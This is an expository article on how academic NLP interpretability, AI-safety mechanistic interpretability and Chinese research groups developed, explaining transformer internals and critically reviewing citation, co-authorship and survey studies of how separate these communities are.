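# Parallel interpretability research in academic NLP, AI safety and China

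## The communities and the ideas they share

Interpretability researchers study how language models turn a text into a prediction. They try to find out what information a model holds at each stage of its computation, and which of its parts produce a given output. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that a training process has adjusted until the network predicts the next piece of a text well. Anyone who has the model can look at the weights, but nobody chose them one by one and they carry no labels, so even the engineers who trained a model may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

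Several groups of researchers work on interpretability. Academic NLP interpretability developed within natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, around the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Safety interpretability comes from people who entered the field through the AI safety community, a network of researchers who worry that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Groups at Chinese universities and companies produce a third body of work, distinguished more by country than by method or place of publication. These divisions are loose, and many people belong to two groups.

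### One sentence through a transformer

The unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". A transformer, the design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, this text has five. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage, "cabinet" has the same embedding in every sentence.

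The easiest way in is the one that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes, which is to follow a single token upward. The list for "cabinet" passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes an update and adds it on:

list after the layer = list before it + attention update + feed-forward update

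Because the parts only add to the list, information stays there until a later part cancels it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream and described it as the channel through which all the parts pass information to each other. Their paper came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and researchers elsewhere have adopted the idea. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases an academic introduction on it, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still starts from it.

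The attention part consists of several attention heads that run side by side. Heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. At token *i*, a head gives every token *j* up to and including *i* a weight a(i,j), with the weights summing to one, and then computes

update at *i* = sum over *j* of a(i,j) × (list at *j*) × W

where W is a matrix of learned weights. The head's work has two separable halves: the weights a(i,j) determine which tokens it draws on, and W determines what it copies from them. The model computes its next word from the list at the last token, "cabinet". To get "are" right it therefore needs some route by which the plural of "keys" reaches that list, and the simplest route would be a head that puts most of its weight on "keys" and copies over the fact that the subject is plural.

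The feed-forward part handles each token on its own. It multiplies the list by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as entries in the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues relay the NLP researcher Mor Geva and colleagues' interpretation of this arrangement as a kind of memory, in which a neuron's incoming weights match a pattern in the text and its outgoing weights are what it adds to the stream when the pattern is present.

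After the last layer, one more matrix converts the list at "cabinet" into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. Because all the updates were additions, the score for "are" is a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step), with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward part and one for the original embedding. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a particular head directly raised the score for "are" relative to "is". The head may also affect the scores indirectly, through later components that use its output, and this calculation doesn't include those effects.

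A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one sentence to the next, the activations differ between "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and most interpretability methods work on that difference.

### Features as directions

The obvious guess is that one neuron in those activations encodes whether the subject is plural, with high values for plural subjects and low values for singular ones. A looser guess is that the model stores this fact as a direction. A list of *d* activations is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space specifies how to combine the *d* numbers into one weighted sum.

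Suppose *d* is two and the direction for "plural subject" is (0.6, 0.8). If the activations after "The keys to the cabinet" are (2, 1), the mixture is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If those after "The key to the cabinet" are (−1, 0.5), it is −0.2. A high value means plural and a low one singular. The direction (1, 0) picks out the first number alone, so a single neuron is a special case of a direction. If the account is correct, moving the activations along the "plural subject" direction should also change the model's choice of verb.

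A feature is a property that a model represents in one of these ways. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions, one of three claims about neural networks that they presented as speculative. They had found neurons that did not fit the simpler view that each neuron represents a single feature. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and suggested that they result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This is possible because, although a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

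When features overlap, each slightly interferes with the others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from the safety side, Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain that the benefits of overlap outweigh this interference when most features are absent most of the time. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean detector for cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature across neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so later layers can still distinguish them.

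The second of the three claims was about circuits. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, forming a part of the network small enough to study by itself. In the cabinet sentence, a circuit might run from whatever marks "keys" as plural, through the head that carries this information to "cabinet", to the components that raise the score of "are".

### How the communities formed

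By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing focused studies of what neural networks had learned about language, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Most were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. Older language software had relied on grammatical categories that people built in by hand, which the new networks did without. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes much of the early work as trying to find out whether and where the networks had learned these categories on their own. It also points to similar analyses from before the deep learning revival.

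The field got a regular meeting in 2018 with the first BlackboxNLP workshop. Its organisers counted 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*). Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper prize for a study of the problem in the cabinet sentence. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell whether the subject was singular or plural, and used it to trace when and where a recurrent language model held that information. They then used the probe's errors to nudge the activations towards the correct answer, which improved the language model's predictions. Two other submissions showed that parts of sentence structure could be recovered from the attention weights of transformers, then a new design for translation.

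In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. The programme chairs explained in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) that understanding the best models had become critical as the community pushed for performance. The track first received 164 submissions. The chairs then moved many papers between tracks and separated out withdrawals and early rejections, and ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) lists a final count of 95 submissions and 29 acceptances. The track's acceptance rate was 30.5%, compared with 22.7% for the whole conference. Two of the three BlackboxNLP organisers served as area chairs.

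The other line began in computer vision. *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 as the first article in the Circuits thread, a series that Chris Olah and others, then at OpenAI, published until April 2021. Their argument that InceptionV1 contains "curve detectors", neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, best illustrates their approach. They generated images to excite such a neuron as much as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron's response weakened as the response of the neuron for the next angle grew. They also worked out a method for detecting curves from the weights, then set all the weights by hand to follow that method, which produced neurons that behaved much like the originals.

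This was a departure for computer vision, where the dominant way to interpret an image classifier was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. A saliency map of a dog photograph may highlight the ears, but it doesn't show what the network computed from them. By 2020, a series of critical papers had also cast doubt on whether the maps reliably identified even the influential pixels. Olah has since confirmed that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. Vision was also close to the default subject of machine learning at the time. Saphra found that papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, were over three times as likely to cite the main vision conference as any ACL conference.

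The same contrast was much weaker in language research, where looking inside the model was ordinary practice. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers had borrowed saliency only occasionally, and had mostly used probes, attention maps, the geometry of activations and the study of single neurons. This slightly understates the use of saliency, since Alishahi and colleagues list it, along with attention maps, among the well-represented approaches at the 2018 workshop.

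Several contributors to the Circuits thread moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended this work to language models. They analysed transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, and found "induction heads", which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the score of B. They write in the introduction that language models had seen no project comparable to the earlier effort to reverse-engineer vision models. This is defensible as a narrow claim about reconstructing a whole model's computation from its weights, and they disclaim novelty for their individual points. But a newcomer could easily take it to mean that nobody had yet studied the inner workings of language models, when the BlackboxNLP workshop had already met four times. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the new work's goals and methods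 as a direct continuation of existing NLP research, but grant that the work on induction heads went further than earlier studies of attention because it explained how pairs of heads work together. That seems a fair division of credit, and it makes the public complaints of 2023 about reinvention easier to understand.

The people who joined this research often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. Many came because of the argument that language models could come to threaten human existence and that understanding them might reduce the danger. The work spread early through safety forums, where a post also titled *Zoom In* recommended the first Circuits article when it came out. From 2021, a mentoring programme called MATS became one of the main ways into the field.

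Each side tells this history differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open the black box, and adds that his own work at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influenced his account. Saphra and Wiegreffe tell it from the NLP side. In an outside review, *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write that the NLP community formed in response to advanced transformers, at about the time mechanistic work was developing on blogs. The dates do not support this, since the NLP studies of 2016 predate both the transformer and the current use of the word "mechanistic".

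Chinese groups have no founding moment like this. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a study of the inner workings of translation networks at ACL in 2017, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count it among the early papers of NLP interpretability. By 2020, China was submitting more papers to ACL than any other country, with 1,084 to the United States' 1,039. These figures cover all topics and are based on the location the contact author gave. The eighth BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Suzhou (ACL, *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, 2025).

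### Telling them apart

A paper's techniques are a poor guide to which community it comes from, because both communities train probes and study attention heads, and the word "mechanistic" has at least four meanings in current use. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead classify papers by their lead authors, regardless of content. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the AI alignment community connected with it. They count it as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers around ACL. This rule correctly places *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on the safety side and the prize-winning 2018 study on the NLP side.

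The rule is hard to apply because one half concerns how a person entered the field and the other concerns whom they work with now. Somebody who started in a safety mentoring programme and now publishes regularly at ACL meets both conditions, while a vision researcher who switched to language models may meet neither. Applying the rule also requires knowing people's careers, which papers seldom describe, so two readers could easily sort the same papers differently.

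Such cases have become common. The organisers of a 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability included both Mor Geva and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 paper. BlackboxNLP (2026) lists Gabriele Sarti, who helped write the primer built on Anthropic's residual stream, as an organiser of its ninth edition, and BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) includes mechanistic interpretability among its topics. The rule therefore works best for the years up to about 2022, when few people belonged to both communities. Another approach is to let people classify themselves. The slides for a talk on Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper call for one show of hands from those who identify with the NLP interpretability community and another from those who identify with the mechanistic community, so people could raise their hands for both.

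## What citation and co-authorship counts show

Two communities that worked in isolation would seldom cite each other's papers or write papers together, and a large enough database makes it possible to count how often they do. Published studies have measured two related things, how much the rest of NLP uses interpretability research and how often AI safety researchers write with AI ethics researchers. Nobody has yet measured the divide between academic NLP interpretability and safety interpretability, but these studies offer ways to measure it and a few warnings.

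### Interpretability inside NLP

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested the complaint that interpretability research has little effect on how people build language models. They began with 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They then used Semantic Scholar, an online index of research, to add the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them. This gave them a citation graph of 185,384 papers linked by 786,376 citations. The team included Mor Geva, whose work on feed-forward layers is part of the research they were assessing.

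Both conferences sort submissions into tracks by subject, and 477 of the starting papers were in the "interpretability and analysis" track. It grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that ran throughout that period. The team included any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside, so the track covers more than model internals. Its much-cited papers include two that present datasets for measuring stereotypes in language models.

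The other 176,000 or so papers had no track, so the team trained a classifier to assign each one to one of 11 tracks or "other" based on its title and abstract. The classifier's F1 score on test papers was 0.61. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

What mattered most was telling interpretability papers from the rest, so the team ran two more checks. The classifier was right about 82 of 105 papers that researchers had named in a survey (78.1%), and about 488 of 556 papers that two team members had labelled by hand (87.8%). The higher figure is the weaker evidence. By the team's count, 506 of the 556 were not interpretability papers, so a classifier that never used the label would have scored 91%. On these papers its precision was 1.0 and its recall 0.42, which means that it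 raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the interpretability papers. (The published numbers don't fit together perfectly: missing 58% of 50 papers makes 29 errors, not 68.)

The main result is that most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield, and the classifier's misses inflate that share. Mosbach and colleagues call their estimates conservative because the classifier identifies too few interpretability papers. But when it misses one, that paper's citations to other interpretability papers are counted as coming from outside the subfield. The team's second count is safer because it uses only ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks. In that count, 846 of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers, and the other 62.9% came from elsewhere in NLP.

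Many citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield. Interpretability papers also cite each other disproportionately, since they made up only about 5% of the starting set but supplied 37% of the citations. That level of self-citation is roughly average for an NLP track. Outside interest varies widely by subject. Interpretability papers accounted for 11.2% of the references in papers from the large language models track, compared with 1.3% in sentiment analysis.

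Total citations are a poor way to compare subfields, because a handful of famous papers can account for most of them. The team therefore used the Citation Success Index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen paper from group A has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from group B published in the same year. For example, if A's three papers have 2, 5 and 100 citations and B's have 3, 4 and 6, A's average is about 36 and B's is about 4. But A's paper has more citations in only five of the nine possible pairs, so the index is 56%. It would still be 56% if the paper with 100 citations had 10,000. For 2023, interpretability scored 57.1% against machine translation, a modest lead given that 50% would be a tie. Only the ethics and large language model tracks came out ahead of it that year.

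A third measure, betweenness centrality, captures how often a paper acts as a bridge. Two papers with no direct citation between them may still connect through others, and some of those routes are shorter than the rest. For a paper *v*,

betweenness of *v* = average over all pairs (*s*, *t*) of (shortest routes from *s* to *t* through *v*) ÷ (all shortest routes from *s* to *t*)

If a paper on grammar and a paper on translation connect only through a paper on probing, the probing paper gets full betweenness credit for that pair. Interpretability papers published since 2020 had a median betweenness of 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second to large language models at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷, and some tracks had a median of zero. The numbers are tiny because any one paper lies on very few of the routes in such a large graph. Betweenness had a correlation of only 0.328 with citation counts, so it is not just a measure of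 popularity. But it counts a passing mention the same as a citation to work that a paper builds on.

The team separated the two using labels that Semantic Scholar attaches to citations. One label gives the citation's purpose (background, methods or comparing results), and another marks some citations as "highly influential". Influential interpretability papers were mostly cited as background, whereas other NLP researchers' most-cited papers were mostly cited for their methods. The team also examined 456 outside papers that were strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias, which is good evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to anything practical.

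The pattern is different among the 50 most-cited outside papers, of which 22 had a highly influential citation to an interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential outside work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. That seems slightly harsh given 22 out of 50. They also give no equivalent figure for another subfield, so it is hard to tell whether 22 is low. Translation research, for example, may have influenced few of the leading papers too.

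These counts don't measure safety interpretability directly. The team acknowledges that the starting set leaves out the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, the BlackboxNLP workshop, Anthropic's posts, and the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some safety papers presumably enter the graph because an ACL paper cites them, but the classifier assigns them to an NLP track, as it does every other paper.

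### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship instead of citations. They compared AI safety, which is concerned with loss of control and catastrophe, with AI ethics, which concentrates on fairness, accountability and the harms AI already causes. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. They scored each author on all of that person's papers together. The author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

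Their central measure is homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group. Suppose that, of ten co-author links, five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join one of each. Homophily is then (5 + 3) ÷ 10, or 80%. It can also be calculated for each group. Safety researchers take part in seven links, five of which stay inside the group, so their figure is 71%. Ethics researchers take part in five, three of which stay inside the group, so their figure is 60%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups counts against each group separately but only once in the total. If the groups were equal in size and people picked co-authors at random, homophily would be about 50%.

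Homophily in the real network was 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe this as more than four in five collaborations taking place between people who focus exclusively on one field, but that can't be right on their own definitions. Someone whose papers are all pure safety cannot have co-written one with someone whose papers are all pure ethics, because the joint paper would have to be both. If the network contained only such people, no link would cross between the fields and homophily would be 100%. The calculation must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, to a side. The 83.1% is better read as a measure of which way people lean.

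The homophily measure is also partly circular. A shared paper counts towards the scores of all its co-authors, and many people in the network have only a few papers, so co-authors' scores will be similar even if they don't choose each other by field. Roytburg and Miller found significantly higher homophily in the real network than in networks with shuffled labels or randomly rewired links. Neither comparison removes this effect, so part of the gap between 50% and 83% comes from the method.

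The same data look less divided in a network of papers linked by shared authors. Homophily drops to 71.2% overall and to 46.5% for safety papers alone, so more than half of the safety papers' counted links lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of people who publish in both fields. That is plausible, because one person with four safety papers and four ethics papers creates 16 links between the fields. For the same reason, the paper network is a poor measure of how many people publish in both.

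They then traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. Of these chains, 58.0% passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, and 88.1% passed through the top 5%. (The abstract attributes the 5% result to papers, but the results table counts authors.) When they shuffled the labels, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration is therefore what any network with a few very prolific members would produce, and the split between safety and ethics adds only a little.

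Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection is unusually fragile and decays faster than in the random networks once the best-connected people are removed, but their figures seem to contradict this. Removing the top 100 people reduced the top 5% share by about 6 percentage points in the real network, by 9 with shuffled labels and by 33 with rewired links.

The divide looks smaller when measured by distance, which is probably the more accurate measure. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with an expected 21.5% if labels were random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field and within-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

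These data apply to interpretability only by analogy, and the 83.1% figure does not measure how separate the two interpretability communities are. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "mechanistic interpretability" are all on the list of safety keywords, so a probing study from ACL and a circuit study by someone from the safety community would be counted in the same group. Co-authorship also misses some contact, since people can read and cite each other for years without writing a paper together. The data exclude preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community's interpretability work first appeared. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, acknowledges that it has the same gap.

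### Searching by name

An easier approach is to search a database for "mechanistic interpretability". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka did this in April 2025 with Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed, three large indexes of academic papers. Web of Science returned 24 papers.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two problems. The first, which they call exclusion, is that many relevant papers never use the phrase. Their authors may not know it, or may work on a method such as probing that is older than the label. The databases also don't cover blogs and forums. The second problem is broadness, because biologists, physicians and engineers also use "mechanistic" for explanations that identify causes. One PubMed result combined machine learning with mechanistic models of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Adding "neural networks" to the search lost too many relevant papers, so the researchers added "machine learning"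 instead and presented only the Scopus results.

The measured size of the field depends heavily on such choices. Web of Science listed nine papers with the phrase for 2023, while Mosbach and colleagues counted 160 interpretability and analysis papers at two conferences that year. Their category is much wider, but the Web of Science figure still plainly doesn't show how many people were studying the insides of models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 mechanistic interpretability papers across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system that carries out interpretability research, uses the largest of these collections, about 13,000 papers and blog posts. Its developers gathered them and sorted them by subject, setting and method, partly because researchers often describe closely related mechanisms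 in different words, which a word search will miss.

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" is no better at telling the communities apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that NLP researchers increasingly call their own work mechanistic, partly to attract students and grants, and that the word now often covers everyone in interpretability. Growth in the phrase's use therefore reflects both new research and older lines of research under a new name. A search for the phrase in papers from 2019 would find hardly any of the work NLP researchers presented at BlackboxNLP that year.

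### The count that is missing

No published study appears to have counted citations between academic NLP interpretability and safety interpretability. The closest, *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026), compares whole fields, using 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 from NLP conferences, computer vision conferences and NeurIPS. Most of the analysis uses links that the researchers inferred from the papers' texts, but as a check they also collected 138,049 actual citations among the papers. They divided the number of citations from one field to another by the number expected if authors ignored field when choosing what to cite.

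From 2022 to 2024, NLP papers cited other NLP papers at 1.99 times the expected rate. NeurIPS papers cited NLP papers at 0.38 times the expected rate, and vision papers did so at 0.11 times. Safety interpretability grew out of vision research, and some of its work is published at machine learning conferences, so a safety paper at NeurIPS that doesn't cite ACL papers may just reflect the usual citation pattern there.

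Much of the data for a direct test already exists. Mosbach and colleagues have released their graph, and the collection behind *Mechanist* includes citation links for its papers, as well as blog posts, mainly from Anthropic and Goodfire, two companies that do interpretability research. Somebody would still need to add posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and extract the hyperlinks from all the posts, since posts often link to earlier work instead of listing references.

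Assigning researchers to communities is harder. Keywords are inadequate for the reasons above. Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule, which is based on how the lead authors entered the field, is a better start if two people apply it independently and put the many researchers with ties to both communities in a separate category. Both people should judge each researcher on their background before the papers being counted, to avoid repeating the circularity in Roytburg and Miller's co-author network.

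The comparison should also stay within a topic, because a paper on attention heads has no duty to cite work on stereotypes. For each topic and year, the measure would be

ratio = citations from safety papers to NLP papers ÷ citations expected from NLP's share of the earlier papers

Suppose that safety papers on probing from 2022 contain 200 citations to earlier probing papers, and that NLP researchers wrote 70% of those earlier papers. If community made no difference, the expected number of citations to NLP papers would be 140. If the actual number is 42, the ratio of actual to expected citations is 0.3. A second ratio would measure citations from NLP papers to safety papers. Shuffling the community labels among papers with the same topic, year and venue would show how large a gap could arise by chance or from a conference's general citation habits.

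If the 2023 complaints about reinvention were fair, the citation ratio from safety to NLP should be low for 2021 and 2022. If the communities have since merged, both ratios should have risen towards one. If only one ratio stayed low, that would suggest that one community was ignoring the other, rather than that the two were isolated from each other.

Even a ratio of one would not rule out duplicated work. Someone can cite an earlier paper in a long list of background references and then repeat its experiment without noticing, and influential interpretability papers mostly receive background citations. To find duplication, the team would have to read pairs of papers with closely similar methods or results and check whether the later one cites the earlier one and credits it for the idea.

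## What researchers say, and where they publish

Without a count of citations between the two communities, the best evidence of how separate they are is what their members say about each other and where they publish. One survey covers part of this. The rest comes mostly from social media and forum threads, where people are more likely to post if they are annoyed.

### A survey of NLP researchers

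Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, in addition to building their citation graph. They advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and NLP mailing lists, and encouraged people to take part even if they knew nothing about interpretability. Most respondents (61%) did not work on interpretability. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only five respondents were full professors. Almost all respondents (133 of 138) called interpretability research important, but this means little because people with no interest in the subject presumably skipped the 12-minute questionnaire.

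The median respondent who worked on interpretability "often" used its concepts day to day, and the median outsider "sometimes" did. Among outsiders, 60% got research ideas from it (compared with 91% of insiders), 65% said it changed their picture of what models can and can't do (77% of insiders), and 59% used it to support explanations of their own results (64% of insiders). Only nine people said it had no influence on their work. Among respondents, 72% thought interpretability very important for research on bias, while 31% thought it unimportant for the engineering of large language models.

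Most respondents agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly from 2019 to 2024 without interpretability findings, but not that progress would have been impossible. Those who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these insiders may know the field better. Alternatively, the two groups may have different papers in mind, since insiders have read many ordinary papers and outsiders have probably read only the famous ones. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and if it is right, the groups may not disagree much. The team also deliberately left "progress" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of benchmark scores and others of scientific understanding.

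Forty-two people answered an optional question about what interpretability research lacks. About ten of them, a quarter, said it lacks a big picture that would unite the separate findings. The next most frequent complaints were that the work has little practical use, doesn't improve models and doesn't lead to action. About four people mentioned the lack of agreement on which methods to trust. With numbers this small, a few more replies could have changed the order. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected the idea that the research has to be useful at all.

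The survey has only indirect evidence on the divide between NLP and safety, because the team did not ask respondents which community they belonged to. Twenty-one respondents ticked "safety" as a research area, but the questionnaire defined it as security, privacy, misinformation and attacks on models. The list of influential papers is more helpful, since Mosbach and colleagues classed five of the 29 papers named more than once as mechanistic interpretability and seven as probing. The questionnaire also gave "residual stream" and "induction heads" as examples of interpretability concepts, alongside probing. So by spring 2024, at least some NLP researchers were reading mechanistic work and using its vocabulary.

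### Complaints about ignored work

In 2023, researchers who called their work mechanistic began to publish at academic conferences. Several academics objected on social media that these researchers were ignoring earlier work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe collected the posts.

Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher at the Technion in Israel and an organiser of BlackboxNLP, made the most specific complaint, about a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models through their internal representations. He called the paper important but said its authors had ignored much of the relevant research from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines.

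Jacob Andreas of MIT was more sarcastic, and announced "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi said another finding reminded him of a 2014 paper on word meanings, though he allowed that current models probably do the same thing much better. In 2024 Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch mechanistic researchers rediscover that activations can form curved shapes, and recommended an earlier paper so that they could "skip some steps". Andreas wrote that same year that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be mainly the authors' social network.

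These posts are good evidence that established researchers felt ignored, but much weaker evidence of how often safety papers overlooked earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe chose them as illustrations, and people don't post about papers that cite earlier work adequately. Some of the critics had also written papers that the newcomers could have cited, so they had expertise but also an interest in being cited. Belinkov's complaint is the most useful because anyone can check it against the paper. Even then, a reader can't tell from a missing reference whether the authors didn't know about the earlier work or knew about it and thought it irrelevant.

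BlackboxNLP tried to bring the groups together. Belinkov publicly asked mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues even if they disagreed with other approaches to interpretability. The sixth workshop, in Singapore on 7 December 2023, ended with an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability, to which the organisers had invited researchers from that community. The panellists discussed the divide, and Neel Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had begun to take peer-reviewed machine learning conferences more seriously but had not done the same for specialised NLP venues, though the workshop's programme lists a talk that morning on a paper he wrote with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg.

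In slides for a talk at the 2024 workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe still reported that mechanistic researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". They give no attendance figures, and because they were speaking at an NLP workshop, they would have noticed mechanistic researchers missing from NLP venues more readily than NLP researchers missing from safety forums.

### Advice not to read

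Criticism from inside the safety community is harder to attribute to academics guarding their territory. Stephen Casper of MIT, who posts on the community's forums as "scasper", began a series of critical posts in February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. In a later post, he said he often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to dive into projects rather than focus much on reading the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces project experience, but thought that neglecting outside work was likely to lead to insularity and blind spots. He added that people in the community used "traditional interpretability" as a mildly pejorative name for all interpretability work that was not mechanistic.

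Casper also listed several ideas that he believed the safety community had renamed or repeated. To show how narrow the community's interests were, he pointed to a survey of interpretability methods he had co-written. Only four of its 21 subsections drew significantly on the community's work, and only one was about circuits. These counts depend on how the survey divides up the subject, but they suggest that people who read only the safety forums were missing most of it.

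One commenter agreed with Casper and saw the same habit in safety research on how an AI could infer human values from behaviour. Another, who had just moved into interpretability and had spent the past week skimming the wider literature, found the references timely. A third thought Casper used "reinventing" too broadly, including cases where researchers had merely failed to draw on a related field.

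One commenter voted strongly against the post because they considered reinvention valuable. People often understand an idea better when they work it out themselves, and a second version may suit new problems better than the first. The residual stream is arguably an example, since engineers had been building networks whose layers add to a running total for years before Elhage and colleagues made that total central to their analysis of transformers.

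Replying to a post that defended this view, Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that it was reliably good. He thought it had caused confusion and redundant work in the cases at issue, and said that differences in terminology had confused and limited him personally. Casper seems to have the stronger argument. The defence applies to people who work out an idea alone and then look up what others have done with it, but the advice he was criticising discouraged people from looking it up.

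His account of that advice is first-hand, but he doesn't say how many people gave it. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer some support. They found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their review of language model research in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out BlackboxNLP's first years and nearly all the work that the 2023 complaints were about.

In another forum thread, someone asked why safety researchers dismissed the large academic field of interpretability. A mechanistic interpretability researcher replied that they had rarely found academic work interesting or useful, but admitted that they hadn't read widely and might just be a chauvinist. They thought that many academics judged an explanation by whether people found it helpful, and that others cared too much about abstractions such as syntax trees and too little about what happens inside the model. The first criticism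 fits some research on explanations for users, but neither fits Giulianelli and colleagues' prize-winning 2018 study of grammatical number very well, since they worked directly on a network's activations.

### Habits that kept the groups apart

This did not require hostility, because the groups' working habits gave them few chances to meet. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack chats, or at invitation-only workshops, including one at MIT in 2023. For example, in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), the interpretability team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote up discussions among researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, the safety organisation Redwood Research and elsewhere. The team named no university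 among the participating organisations and said that the post was not a review of past work.

Anyone could read such posts for free, but they had to know where to look. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have thought NLP researchers stayed away from the forums because they weren't interested, when many NLP researchers didn't know that a new community was growing there.

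Some members of the safety community opposed publication on principle because they worried that a better understanding of language models would help companies build more capable and more dangerous ones. Others argued for more contact with academics. Casper thought the worry applied to safety research in general, and that interpretability tools were most likely less risky in this respect than training models on human feedback.

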